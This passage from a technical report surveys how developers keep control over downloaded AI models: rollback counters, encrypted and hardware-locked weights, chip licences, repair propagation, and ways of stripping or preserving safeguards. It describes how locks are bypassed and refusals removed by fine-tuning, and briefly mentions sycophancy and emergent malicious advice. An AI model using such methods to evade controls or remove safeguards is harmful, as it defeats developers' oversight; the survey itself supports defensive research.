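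Because the data is stored elsewhere, Rollbaccine can detect a rollback, fetch the missing data and continue. A system that only detects rollbacks has to stop, and the data may be lost. Recovery is a large advantage for a cloud customer, but a developer who wants to enforce a limit on a local operator may need only detection, since the operator who restored the old state is the one who suffers when the program stops.

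CVM-Store, by Sommer and colleagues, is a storage system for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the cloud company. That protection doesn't cover the disk, so CVM-Store encrypts and checks the stored data itself, and relies on an outside counter service to detect old copies. Contacting the service after every write would be slow, so the system can group many writes and confirm them together. In their tests, the time between confirmations could range from 1 to 281 milliseconds. After a crash, the store may return to the last confirmed group, so a longer interval makes the system faster but leaves more recent work open to rollback. Similarly, if a laptop sent a hash of its log to an auditor once a day, its operator could erase anything logged since the last report.

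| System | Where the record is | Main assumptions | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir (2011) | A security chip in the same machine | The program is deterministic, and nobody physically attacks the hardware | 76 ms per request |
| ROTE (2017) | Other machines in a group | Enough machines are honest and reachable, and nobody resets them all | 1 to 2 ms per update on a local network |
| Nimble (2023) | An outside ledger service | Programmers identify the data to protect and change their software | Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast on write-heavy work |
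| Rollbaccine (2025) | Copies of the disk on other machines | The processor's protection holds, and a copy of the data survives | At most 19% in most tests, but 71% lower throughput in a mail-server test |
| CVM-Store (2026) | An outside counter service | The service is trustworthy and verifies which virtual machine is contacting it | About 1% when writing large files, 1% to 19% when reading them |

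The overheads are not directly comparable, since the researchers used different hardware and measured different tasks. But the later systems are much more practical than Memoir, because they rely on machines that the operator does not control.

A counter can also fail if the operator runs two copies of a program at once. Suppose a program will allow three more attempts and checks the counter only when it starts. Two copies that start from the latest file both pass the check, and each allows three attempts. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined the designs of 72 applications and found 14 open to such attacks. Three of the 14 already used a counter that protected them against rollback.

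SGX allows this because it doesn't limit how many copies of a protected program the operator can start, and all copies on one processor can decrypt the same saved files. One application in the survey avoids the problem by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for a second copy or any other program. Briongos and colleagues developed a less restrictive method in earlier work. Each copy repeatedly fills the same part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and measures whether anything else has displaced its data. A second copy would displace the data in a recognisable pattern.

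### Rollback as a legitimate repair

Operators restore old states mainly to repair things, although the discussion so far has treated doing so as a form of cheating. A strict counter blocks both an administrator undoing a faulty update and someone trying to regain a used-up trial, because it cannot tell them apart. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) object that earlier systems wrongly treat every rollback as hostile. They built REBOUND, which permits a rollback if it complies with a policy and leaves a record.

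REBOUND saves a restored version as a new version. Suppose version 8 of a program is faulty and the administrator wants version 6. The system checks whether the policy allows this person to restore that version. If so, it raises the counter to 9 and saves the contents of version 6 as the new state, with a log entry on who restored it and why. If an outsider later supplies the original version 6 file, the system rejects it because it has the wrong number. The administrator can also forbid a version, for example because it contains a security hole.

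In REBOUND, each new signature covers the history and the policy decisions, which prevents an attacker from passing off an old list of available versions as current. An ordinary counter system with a restore button added would be open to this attack because it would keep the list in ordinary storage. An attacker who controlled that storage could supply an old list with its genuine old signature, and the administrator might then choose a version that a colleague had since removed from the list as dangerous.

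In REBOUND, Burke and colleagues do not let the application write its own audit log, because a faulty or malicious application could leave out entries, change their order or record its actions incorrectly. A separate protected program carries out every change and records it at the same moment, so no change can happen without an entry. The auditor has to trust that program and the hardware it runs on, but not the application.

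In tests on GitLab CI, a service that builds and releases software automatically, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complicated ones, which can take minutes or hours. After 100 releases, an update or a restore took 0.5 to 1 second per protected item, and an auditor could query the history in under 13 milliseconds. The application needs small changes to work with REBOUND.

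A similar design could let the operator of a local agent restore damaged files while the count of attempts and the list of used approvals stayed current. Its value to outsiders would depend on who wrote the policy. An operator who writes it alone can authorise any rollback. The log can then only show afterwards that the rollback happened, and only if the protected hardware is sound and someone other than the operator reads the log.

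### What an offline machine can guarantee

A machine with no network connection can still hold a record that its operator cannot roll back, provided that the record is in hardware the operator cannot rewrite. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a system for this situation that adds state continuity and a protected timer to the processor's trusted firmware. The paper's example is a car owner who may want to unlock paid features or remove a speed limit, and who has unlimited time with the vehicle in the garage. Many vehicles already have storage chips with a replay-protected block, an area that rejects attempts to write old data again. State continuity added less than 1.5% to running time.

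On hardware of this kind, an offline program can enforce a lifetime limit of 50 tasks, reject an old copy of its own state and keep a log that an inspector can later check for missing entries. It can also bill for hours of use, because the timer measures how long the protected program has run. This works only if the owner cannot break into the chip or its firmware. An ordinary home computer may not have the necessary parts. Briongos and colleagues note that Intel has dropped SGX from its newest desktop processors and kept it for servers. Sommer and colleagues note that the protected virtual machines that have largely replaced SGX have no counter of their own.

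Some guarantees are impossible offline, however good the hardware is. The program cannot detect that the developer has issued a ban, or that a manager has withdrawn an approval, since the machine was disconnected. Two offline machines can each accept the same single-use approval, unless it names the machine it is for, because neither can check whether the other has used it. The program cannot alert anyone to an attempted rollback until somebody reconnects or inspects the machine. It also cannot make the operator keep it running. Parno and colleagues exclude that threat from their analysis because an attacker could always switch off the computer.

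These guarantees cover only the protected program. If the developer has published the weights in the ordinary way, the operator can load them into a different inference engine that has no usage counter or log. Limiting use of the model therefore also requires weights that run only in the protected program.

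## Locks: keeping a downloaded model from running without permission

A developer can let customers run a model on their own machines without publishing weights that anyone can use. It distributes a locked copy and gives the key only to operators it approves. The operator's questions and documents stay on the local machine, while the developer tries to keep the power to grant permission, limit it to certain tasks or revoke it. Most of these designs are for models that companies would otherwise keep on their own servers, and they are meant as much to protect an expensive product as to prevent misuse.

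A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can use them. If it does so in memory the operator can read, the operator can save an unencrypted copy and never need permission again. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by calculating on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that needed several minutes for one pass through the network. A practical lock therefore depends on where decryption happens and who can see the decrypted weights.

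### Encrypted and keyed weights

Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SECNEURON*, encrypt a model once and then give each operator keys for particular tasks. A hospital might get the keys for medical questions but not those for writing code. The method works on neurons, small units of the network that each have their own weights. The developer measures how strongly each neuron responds to sample text from every task, then calculates

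score for a task = response to that task − λ × strongest response to any other task

where λ sets the penalty for being useful elsewhere. With λ = 1, a neuron that responds at 0.9 to code and at most 0.2 to anything else scores 0.7 for code. If it also responds at 0.8 to medical text, it scores only 0.1.

The developer encrypts the highest-scoring neurons for each task under that task's key. Neurons that matter to two tasks have a separate key, which an operator with permission for either task can obtain. The model comes with all these keys in encrypted form, together with rules such as "the institution is a hospital and has a licence". The developer sends the operator a personal key, which decrypts only the neuron keys whose rules that operator meets. Software on the operator's machine then decrypts the permitted neurons and removes the rest.

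Changing permissions for OPT-6.7b required sending 694 bytes instead of a new 6.4 GB file. Decryption took between 45 and 167 seconds, depending on the method. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly. When they withheld the keys for code and email, accuracy on code fell from 71.7% to 25.0%. Accuracy on mathematics, which was still permitted, fell from 65.8% to 62.1%, more than the 2% loss they report as the general result.

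The lock was weaker on a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-27b. The main claim is that the lock keeps accuracy on forbidden tasks below 25%, but in some configurations this model still reached 50.8% on code and 47.0% on mathematics. The researchers argue that predicting common tokens is easier than writing a working program, and they show an example in which the model fails to produce meaningful code even though its accuracy on code is still above 35%. A single example at that level does not establish what a model at 50.8% could do.

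SecNeuron treats the operator as the attacker. An operator who never receives the key for a task would need up to 2¹²⁸ attempts to guess it, which is impossible in practice. But the operator might retrain the missing skill into the unlocked part of the network, however strong the encryption is. The permitted neurons are also stored decrypted on the operator's machine. The developer can refuse further keys but cannot make the operator delete those neurons, so anyone who keeps a copy can go on using them indefinitely. Operators with different permissions can also combine their neurons, and if together they have permission for every task, they can rebuild the whole model.

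Some locks fail when a developer updates the model. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models protected by three earlier locks and found that people without the key could then get up to 93.4% accuracy. Their own lock, AdaLoc, uses part of the model as the key. The developer sets the 5% of neurons with the largest weights to zero and stores their original values separately. To unlock the model, software writes those values back. The developer confines all later training to the same 5%, so an update replaces only the key and the other 95% can stay unchanged on customers' machines.

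Removing so few weights does so much damage because the loss compounds from layer to layer. In the paper's simplified network, removing the largest 5% of weights from each of L layers reduces the upper limit on output variation to at most 0.95ᴸ of its former value. With 50 layers, the limit falls to at most about 8%. A model whose output barely varies gives almost the same answer to every input.

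In one test, an image classifier sorted pictures into 100 categories with 88.9% accuracy with the key and 1.0% without it, which is no better than chance. Confining training to the key usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but one language classifier reached 66.2% on a set of tweets, compared with 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers then tried to repair locked models without the key, using up to 20% of the original kind of training data, and reached at best 28.3% accuracy on ten categories of clothing, where guessing gives 10%. They tested only classifiers, which choose from a fixed list, and note that models that generate text may behave differently.

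AdaLoc is designed to stop an outsider who has stolen the locked file, and it assumes that whoever stores the key can be trusted. A licensed operator who can read the key in ordinary memory can save it with the rest of the model, which removes the lock. Keeping the key in protected hardware would prevent this, but Wang and colleagues say that programs running there typically have about 10 MB of protected memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a key made up of 5% of the weights takes up 0.8 GB, or 80 times as much.

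CryptoTensors, the design by Zhu and colleagues, puts the lock in the file format. It extends Safetensors, a common format for publishing weights. The developer encrypts each table of weights with its own key, encrypts those keys with a master key, and writes the conditions of use into the file. When an operator opens the model, the loading program goes through these steps:

1. It checks the developer's signature on the file's header, which shows whether anyone has altered the conditions.
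2. It checks the conditions that apply to the local machine.
3. It fetches the master key, either from a local file or from a server that checks a further set of conditions.
4. It decrypts each table when the model first needs it and keeps the result in ordinary memory.

The lock mainly slows loading. In vLLM, a 32-billion-parameter model took 112 seconds to load instead of 8, but then generated text at almost its normal speed. Zhu and colleagues describe the average slowdown as about eightfold, though their measurements for individual models range from sixfold to twentyfold. They leave a demonstration with a working key server to future work.

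The design is meant to stop an attacker who has the file but no key, so it protects a model in transit or on a stolen disk. It offers little protection against an approved operator. The same software saves a model as an ordinary Safetensors file unless the user supplies encryption settings, so an operator could load the locked model once and save an unlocked copy. That copy would run even if the key server refused later requests.

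### Decryption inside trusted hardware

A lock can keep working after the weights are decrypted only if the operator cannot read the memory that holds them. Trusted execution environments, described in the previous section, are meant to provide such memory. The operator starts the model program in the protected part of the processor, and the processor signs a hash of that program with a key its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. The developer's server checks the attestation and sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected program can read. The operator can then send questions and receive answers but cannot read the program's memory with ordinary software.

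In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a version for phones and similar devices using TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates a small protected system from the ordinary operating system. The model file stays encrypted in storage. Its key is stored on the device too, encrypted under another key that the hardware protects, so the device can unlock the model without a network connection.

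Memory is the main obstacle on a phone. A compressed version of Llama-3-8B needs about 8 GB, while phones have at most 24 GB in total, so the system cannot permanently set aside that much protected memory. Allocating the memory and decrypting the model for each request would add up to 11.6 seconds before the first token. TZ-LLM avoids most of this delay by decrypting later layers while the device computes earlier ones, which is possible because the model always uses its layers in the same order.

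The protected system also has to share the device's AI accelerator with ordinary apps. On the researchers' test board, the main processor alone took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt, and the accelerator was 12.5 times as fast. TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that loaded the model in the same overlapping way, and it generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

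Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over the ordinary operating system, which includes an owner who has jailbroken the phone. They exclude attacks that infer secrets from clues such as timing. They also exclude physical attacks on the memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt it. These exclusions matter more on a phone than in a guarded data centre, because the owner can take the phone apart.

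*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured the performance overhead of running complete Llama 2 models in protected hardware on larger machines. On a single Intel processor, SGX reduced the speed by about 5% to 6%, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, reduced it by 6% to 11%. When the model was spread over two processors, the overhead rose to between 12% and 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, mainly because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. On Nvidia's H100, the overhead was 4% to 8%, and less for large batches of requests.

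The H100 does not encrypt its own graphics memory. The fast links between H100s are also unprotected, so a model too large for one H100 has to send data through the host computer. Chrapek and colleagues report that Nvidia's newer B100 closes both gaps, but no cloud company offered it in protected mode when they did their tests. They expect the added encryption to slow the B100 down.

Trusted execution environments were designed to protect against the cloud company, its administrators and its other customers, but the operator of a local machine has physical access to it. TEE.fail, a paper published in October 2025, reported extracting Intel's attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. Someone with such a key can sign a false attestation, receive the model's decryption key on an unprotected machine and save the weights. Intel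 does not promise that the technology will stop physical attacks. The lock is therefore strong against an operator who uses only software and much weaker against one equipped for a physical attack, who needs to succeed only once to produce a copy that works everywhere.

Secure hardware can keep an approved operator from removing a filter or usage counter that the developer has built into the protected program. Even when the hardware works as intended, the operator can still ask harmful questions, or collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them.

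Unlike most locks of this kind, AttestLLM, a 2025 design for phones and other personal devices, protects the device maker, which wants only approved models to run on its hardware. Before release, the maker adds a hidden statistical pattern to the model's internal signals, and a protected program on the device later checks for it. The check is meant to stop people from substituting another model or forging the pattern. It does not hide the weights, so anyone who extracts an approved model can still run it on a device without the check.

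| Design | Who issues the key | Where the readable weights are | Offline use | What remains once the weights are decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecNeuron | The developer, for each task | Ordinary memory | Unlimited after the keys arrive | Tasks never permitted stay locked |
| AdaLoc | The developer, with each update | Ordinary memory, unless protected hardware runs the model | Unlimited once the operator has the key | Nothing, if the operator can read the key |
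| CryptoTensors | The developer or a key server | Ordinary memory | Possible with a local key; otherwise the program needs the server at loading | Nothing |
| TZ-LLM | The device, using a key the hardware protects | Protected memory | Works without a connection | The full lock, unless someone breaks the hardware |
| Protected servers | The developer's server, after attestation | Protected memory, though the H100's is unencrypted | Depends on whether the program may keep the key | The full lock, unless someone breaks the hardware |

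### Licences enforced by the chip

The chip itself could be built to work only with a current licence. James Petrie, a researcher on the governance of computing hardware, proposed such a system in 2024 for the processors used in large AI data centres. A regulator would sign a licence for one particular chip, allowing a certain amount of use. The chip's built-in software would check the signature, track use and disable the chip when the allowance ran out. The operator could deliver the next licence on a USB drive, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

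Petrie argued that a software update could add this to existing chips that check their built-in software, block older versions of it and have secure permanent memory. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three features. His paper sets out a design but doesn't measure how much it would slow the chip, though checking one signature per licence should take negligible time. He assumed that the operator would want to keep using the chip after a refusal. He acknowledged that physical tampering could defeat the system, but thought the equipment would be expensive and the attack hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

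A chip licence can stop a model even if the operator has an unencrypted copy of the weights, because the chip stops running when its licence expires. This happens whichever model the chip is running, so an expired licence also blocks harmless uses. The operator can also move the weights to a chip without this lock.

An offline chip cannot receive notice of a ban, so the authority can only enforce one by declining to renew the chip's licence. A ban can therefore take up to one full licence period to take effect. With 30-day licences, the delay averages 15 days if the ban falls at a random point in the period. Shorter licences reduce the delay but give an honest operator less time to recover from a missed renewal.

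A licence's expiry works only if the operator cannot control how the chip measures time. The operator can set back an ordinary clock, so the chip needs a protected one that keeps running when the power is off. The chip could instead count hours of use, with a counter that restoring a snapshot cannot lower, but the licence would then have no fixed end date. A 720-hour licence would last 30 days on a machine that runs continuously and 90 days on one that runs eight hours a day. The chip must also reject a licence it has already used, or the operator could submit the same one every month.

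Location checks are a narrower proposal, meant to detect chips that smugglers have taken to a country under export controls. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = response time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the private key and puts it in a machine near the server. The check also needs a connection, so an operator can avoid it by keeping the chip offline unless a missing reply leads to some penalty, such as an expired licence.

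In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. That August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a kill switch or backdoor in a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He contrasted it with the features that let people find or erase a lost phone, which are optional software under the owner's control. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, so the company also had a commercial reason to reject such controls publicly.

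In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. The software may help a company find its own missing equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

### The case against remote locks

People often run models locally to keep their use private. A key server can record which machine started which model and when, although it does not need to receive the user's questions. A location check also reveals where the machine is. The developer could collect less of this information by issuing longer licences, so that machines contact the server less often, or by delivering licences offline, but either option would make revocation slower.

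Locks also make it less certain that a model will keep working. If the developer goes bankrupt or retires the product, nobody may be left to renew the licence. Brief outages are easier to handle. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which would be serious if a hospital had to contact it for every request. If the hospital holds a 30-day licence and renews it every day, it can keep using the model through a four-week outage. To prepare for a permanent closure, the developer could leave a master key with an independent trustee, who would release it if the company failed, though the customer would then depend on the trustee as well.

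Every licence may also depend on a single signing key. A thief who copied that key could approve any machine. Someone who destroyed it, or took over the renewal server, could let every licence lapse at once. Dividing the key among several organisations reduces both risks. If signing a licence requires any three of five organisations, a thief who steals one organisation's share cannot issue licences, and the others can still issue them if one organisation fails.

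The hardest objection is that a lock gives power to whoever controls renewal. A company could raise its price once customers depend on the model, and a government could order the company to cut off a rival country. The American order of June 2026, which made Anthropic suspend two hosted models, could not have disabled downloaded weights, but a similar order could if the weights had a remote lock. Dividing the signing key among organisations in different countries would make it harder for one government to act alone, but also harder to stop a dangerous operator quickly.

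Defenders of locks can reply that it is often fairer to compare a locked model with a hosted one. A company that would never publish its best weights might agree to distribute a locked copy, which would give its customers privacy for their documents and some protection against network failures. The lock would take something away from users only if it replaced an open release, or if a law imposed it on chips that people could previously use as they liked. The reply is therefore much stronger for a locked model that customers choose to buy than for a compulsory switch in every processor.

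None of these locks can stop people from running weights that a developer has already published unencrypted. Even if the developer encrypts its next model, people can keep running the old one with ordinary software, and chip licences would not stop them from using a processor without the lock. This also limits what a lock on a new model can achieve, because an operator who loses permission can switch to the best open-weight model that fits on the machine, which may be only months behind on broad measures.

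## Correcting or altering a released model

If someone finds a flaw in public weights, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Operators can also repair their own copies, using much the same tools that others use to remove safeguards.

### How a repair reaches users

Suppose a developer discovers that its coding model often writes database programs that outsiders can break into. A developer that hosts the model can repair it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

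If the model is open-weight, the developer trains a repaired version, 1.1, and puts it on the download page. The developer has no list of the people who run version 1.0, so it cannot notify them directly. Those who hear about version 1.1 may have good reasons not to install it, or to go back to 1.0 later. An operator who has spent months adapting instructions and tests to version 1.0 would have to repeat some of that work, and version 1.1 may have new faults.

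Derivatives of version 1.0 keep the flaw, and so do the products built on them. Suppose a software company has fine-tuned version 1.0 on its own code, a volunteer has compressed the result to 4 bits, and a small business runs the compressed file. The repair reaches the business only if the company repeats its fine-tuning on version 1.1, the volunteer compresses the new result, and the business downloads it. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the repair has a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of reaching the business.

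The company could instead subtract the weights of version 1.0 from those of version 1.1 and add the difference to its own weights. This might preserve its fine-tuning, but that training may have changed the same parameters as the repair, so the company would have to test the result. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can make them all fail in the same way.

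### How long old versions stay in use

Local copies send no data back to the developer, so the closest evidence on how quickly users change versions comes from computers left open to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily internet scans from February 2025 to February 2026 for computers running Ollama, a program that runs models locally. The scans found 152,137 addresses and recorded the Ollama version and the models that each one listed.

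For each of five security fixes, researchers identified the addresses that ran a version of Ollama without the fix at the start of the study and checked them again on the last day. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had installed the fix. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran a version without it. The overall share of computers without one of the fixes fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software.

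An operator who replaces a rented server with an updated one may get a new address, which the study would count as a disappearance even though the same operator is still running a server. People who leave a server open to strangers may also be more careless than most.

These figures concern the Ollama software, not the weights. Operators may be slower to replace a model than to install a security fix, because a new model changes the answers and a fix normally does not. But a new model may also give better answers, which is a stronger attraction than a security fix. The lists of models show that old weights persist. Over the year, an average of about 1,420 computers a day listed the default version of Llama 3, compared with about 1,810 for Llama 3.2, which Meta had published before the study began. The lists include every model people had stored, whether or not they used it.

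Old versions also remain popular among people who use open-weight models through commercial hosts, where changing models may require only a new name in the request. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined requests sent through AI Ping, a service connected to many hosts, in the last quarter of 2025. Among the 16 model families they compared, DeepSeek-V3/R1 received 32% of requests and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 about 25%. The researchers suggest this is because customers keep a version they have already tested with their own prompts. They caution that a single quarter cannot show how quickly customers switch versions, which would require following them from each release date.

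### What an operator can change

Suppose a hotel runs a local assistant that answers guests' questions, and the assistant sometimes promises refunds that the hotel does not give. It does this in 40 of 500 test conversations, or 8%. The hotel has six ways to correct it.

| Correction | How to check it | How to reverse it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Repeat the conversations that went wrong and try new ones | Restore the old text | The model may not follow the instruction in a long or unusual conversation |
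| Add a filter | Give it known good and bad answers | Switch it off | The fault is still in the model |
| Train the model further | Test for the fault, then test unrelated tasks and refusals | Remove the added weights or reload the original file | Training can cause new faults |
| Edit particular weights | Ask about the changed fact in other words, and about what follows from it | Reload the original file | Related answers may stay wrong or change unexpectedly |
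| Switch to another model | Run every test again | Reinstall the old model with its old settings | The new model has its own faults |
| Return to an older version | Compare the file's hash, then test for faults that later versions repaired | Reinstall the newer version | Old faults come back |

The hotel should check any correction on conversations it did not use to design the correction, because a new instruction may fix only the 40 known failures. Even if the assistant makes no false refund promises in 500 new conversations, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or six false promises a day among 1,000 guests.

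A filter can miss bad answers and block good ones, so both error rates need checking. At a failure rate of 8%, 80 of every 1,000 conversations a day contain a false promise. A filter that catches 95% of them stops 76 and misses 4. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of the other 920 conversations, it withholds harmless answers from about 18 guests a day. The filter covers only the route it is installed on, so a program that contacts the inference engine directly would receive unfiltered answers.

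Further training can reduce the fault in the model itself. The hotel might write several hundred examples of a polite reply that refers the guest to the manager. It does not need to change the original file, because it can train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which the engine loads alongside the model. The engine multiplies two narrow tables of numbers and adds the result to a table in the model. If the model's table has m rows and n columns, then

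numbers in the adapter = r × (m + n)

where r is the width of the narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in the original table. The hotel can remove the correction by deleting the adapter. If it has merged the adapter into the weights and kept no copy of the original, subtracting it again may leave small rounding errors.

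Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them to write insecure code. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. The hotel should therefore test both how the assistant handles refunds and whether it still refuses to reveal which room a guest is staying in.

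Editing particular weights works better for correcting a wrong fact than for changing a bad habit. But if the nearest railway station is renamed, an edit might make the assistant give the new name when a guest asks for it directly, while its directions to the hotel still use the old one. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, neither weight edits nor training on new facts yet reliably updates related answers like these.

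An operator who keeps the original weights, engine and settings can always return to the earlier model, although this does not cancel refunds the assistant has already promised. By contrast, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody can repeat earlier research on a hosted model after the company retires it.

### Removing safeguards

The hotel could use the same training software to remove the assistant's refusals. The software adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely, whether those answers protect guests' privacy or give out their room numbers. An operator can also undo a developer's repair with further training, or keep using the version from before the repair.

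Removing safeguards used to take some skill, but software now automates much of the process. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

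The creator of the software said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The download count includes repeat downloads.

Google replied that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta assesses models in advance and does not release those that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

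The tests showed that the altered models would answer, but did not show that the answers were accurate enough to help anyone cause harm. Removing a model's refusals reveals little if the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in a model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards grows with the model's size.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

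A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with questions on related biology that are harmless in themselves.

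The researchers first listed technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data and flagged every document containing at least two of them. The stricter filter discarded all the flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final phase to restore the harmless ones. This two-stage method took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

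The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they were given all the choices together, perhaps because they could guess from how the answers were worded.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of text about the excluded subject, adjusting the weights about 10,000 times. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Harmless training on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes text on a forbidden subject.

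The researchers themselves say that 10,000 steps is not much training. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. They think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the harmless documents and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would need dangerous material, which might cost even more, but nobody has measured how much of it would be enough.

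A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when each question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But no model resisted an attacker who first trained it on the subject and then supplied the abstract. This matters for local agents, which may have a search tool and no outside filter. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that researchers have not yet tested whether large models that know nothing about a subject are also worse at searching for it.

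OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, they compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

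This result does not contradict the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI kept about half of the biology data, and a model may learn a fact after seeing it only a few times. The two models compared may also have differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data. But gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as their models, and it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters.

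Filtering probably works better for specialised knowledge than for behaviour. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious requests. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without precise knowledge, but cannot explain a laboratory technique it never learned. Computer security is a harder case because the skills needed to defend a network also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that removing those skills would make a coding model less valuable to its customers.

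### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through "unlearning" methods, and to make that knowledge hard to restore through tamper-resistant training. In one common approach, the developer trains a trial copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the next trial copy learns more slowly. The developer repeats this process many times.

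These methods have repeatedly failed when other researchers tested them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that inventors often claim their methods resist thousands of harmful examples, but that independent attackers have undone even the best ones within several hundred training steps. Bengio and colleagues cite unlearning methods that fewer than 100 examples could reverse. Tse and colleagues describe a case in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough. An inventor usually tests a defence against a few kinds of attack, while an attacker can try others until one works. Methods that take longer to undo tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

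These defences are weak because they usually hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little training can make it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace the knowledge by adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on those documents often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

No known method can withstand unlimited training. The operator controls the software and can change every number in the file. In the worst case, the operator could overwrite all the weights and train the model from the beginning on unfiltered data, as if the safeguard had never existed. Therefore

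cost of removing a safeguard ≤ cost of training a similar model without it

A defence that came close to this limit would still be very useful, because few groups can afford to train a leading model. Present methods fall far short of it. If an attack costs $100, making it a hundred times as expensive raises the cost to $10,000. That would deter most casual users but not a well-funded group, and a group that succeeds can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

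### Why defences have to come before release

A developer can filter training data only before or during training. If it later discovers that the filter missed something important, it may have to retrain the model from scratch, and the old version will remain available. A developer can add tamper-resistant training to a finished model, but this protects only the copies people download afterwards, and an attacker can still use the earlier version, which is easier to tamper with.

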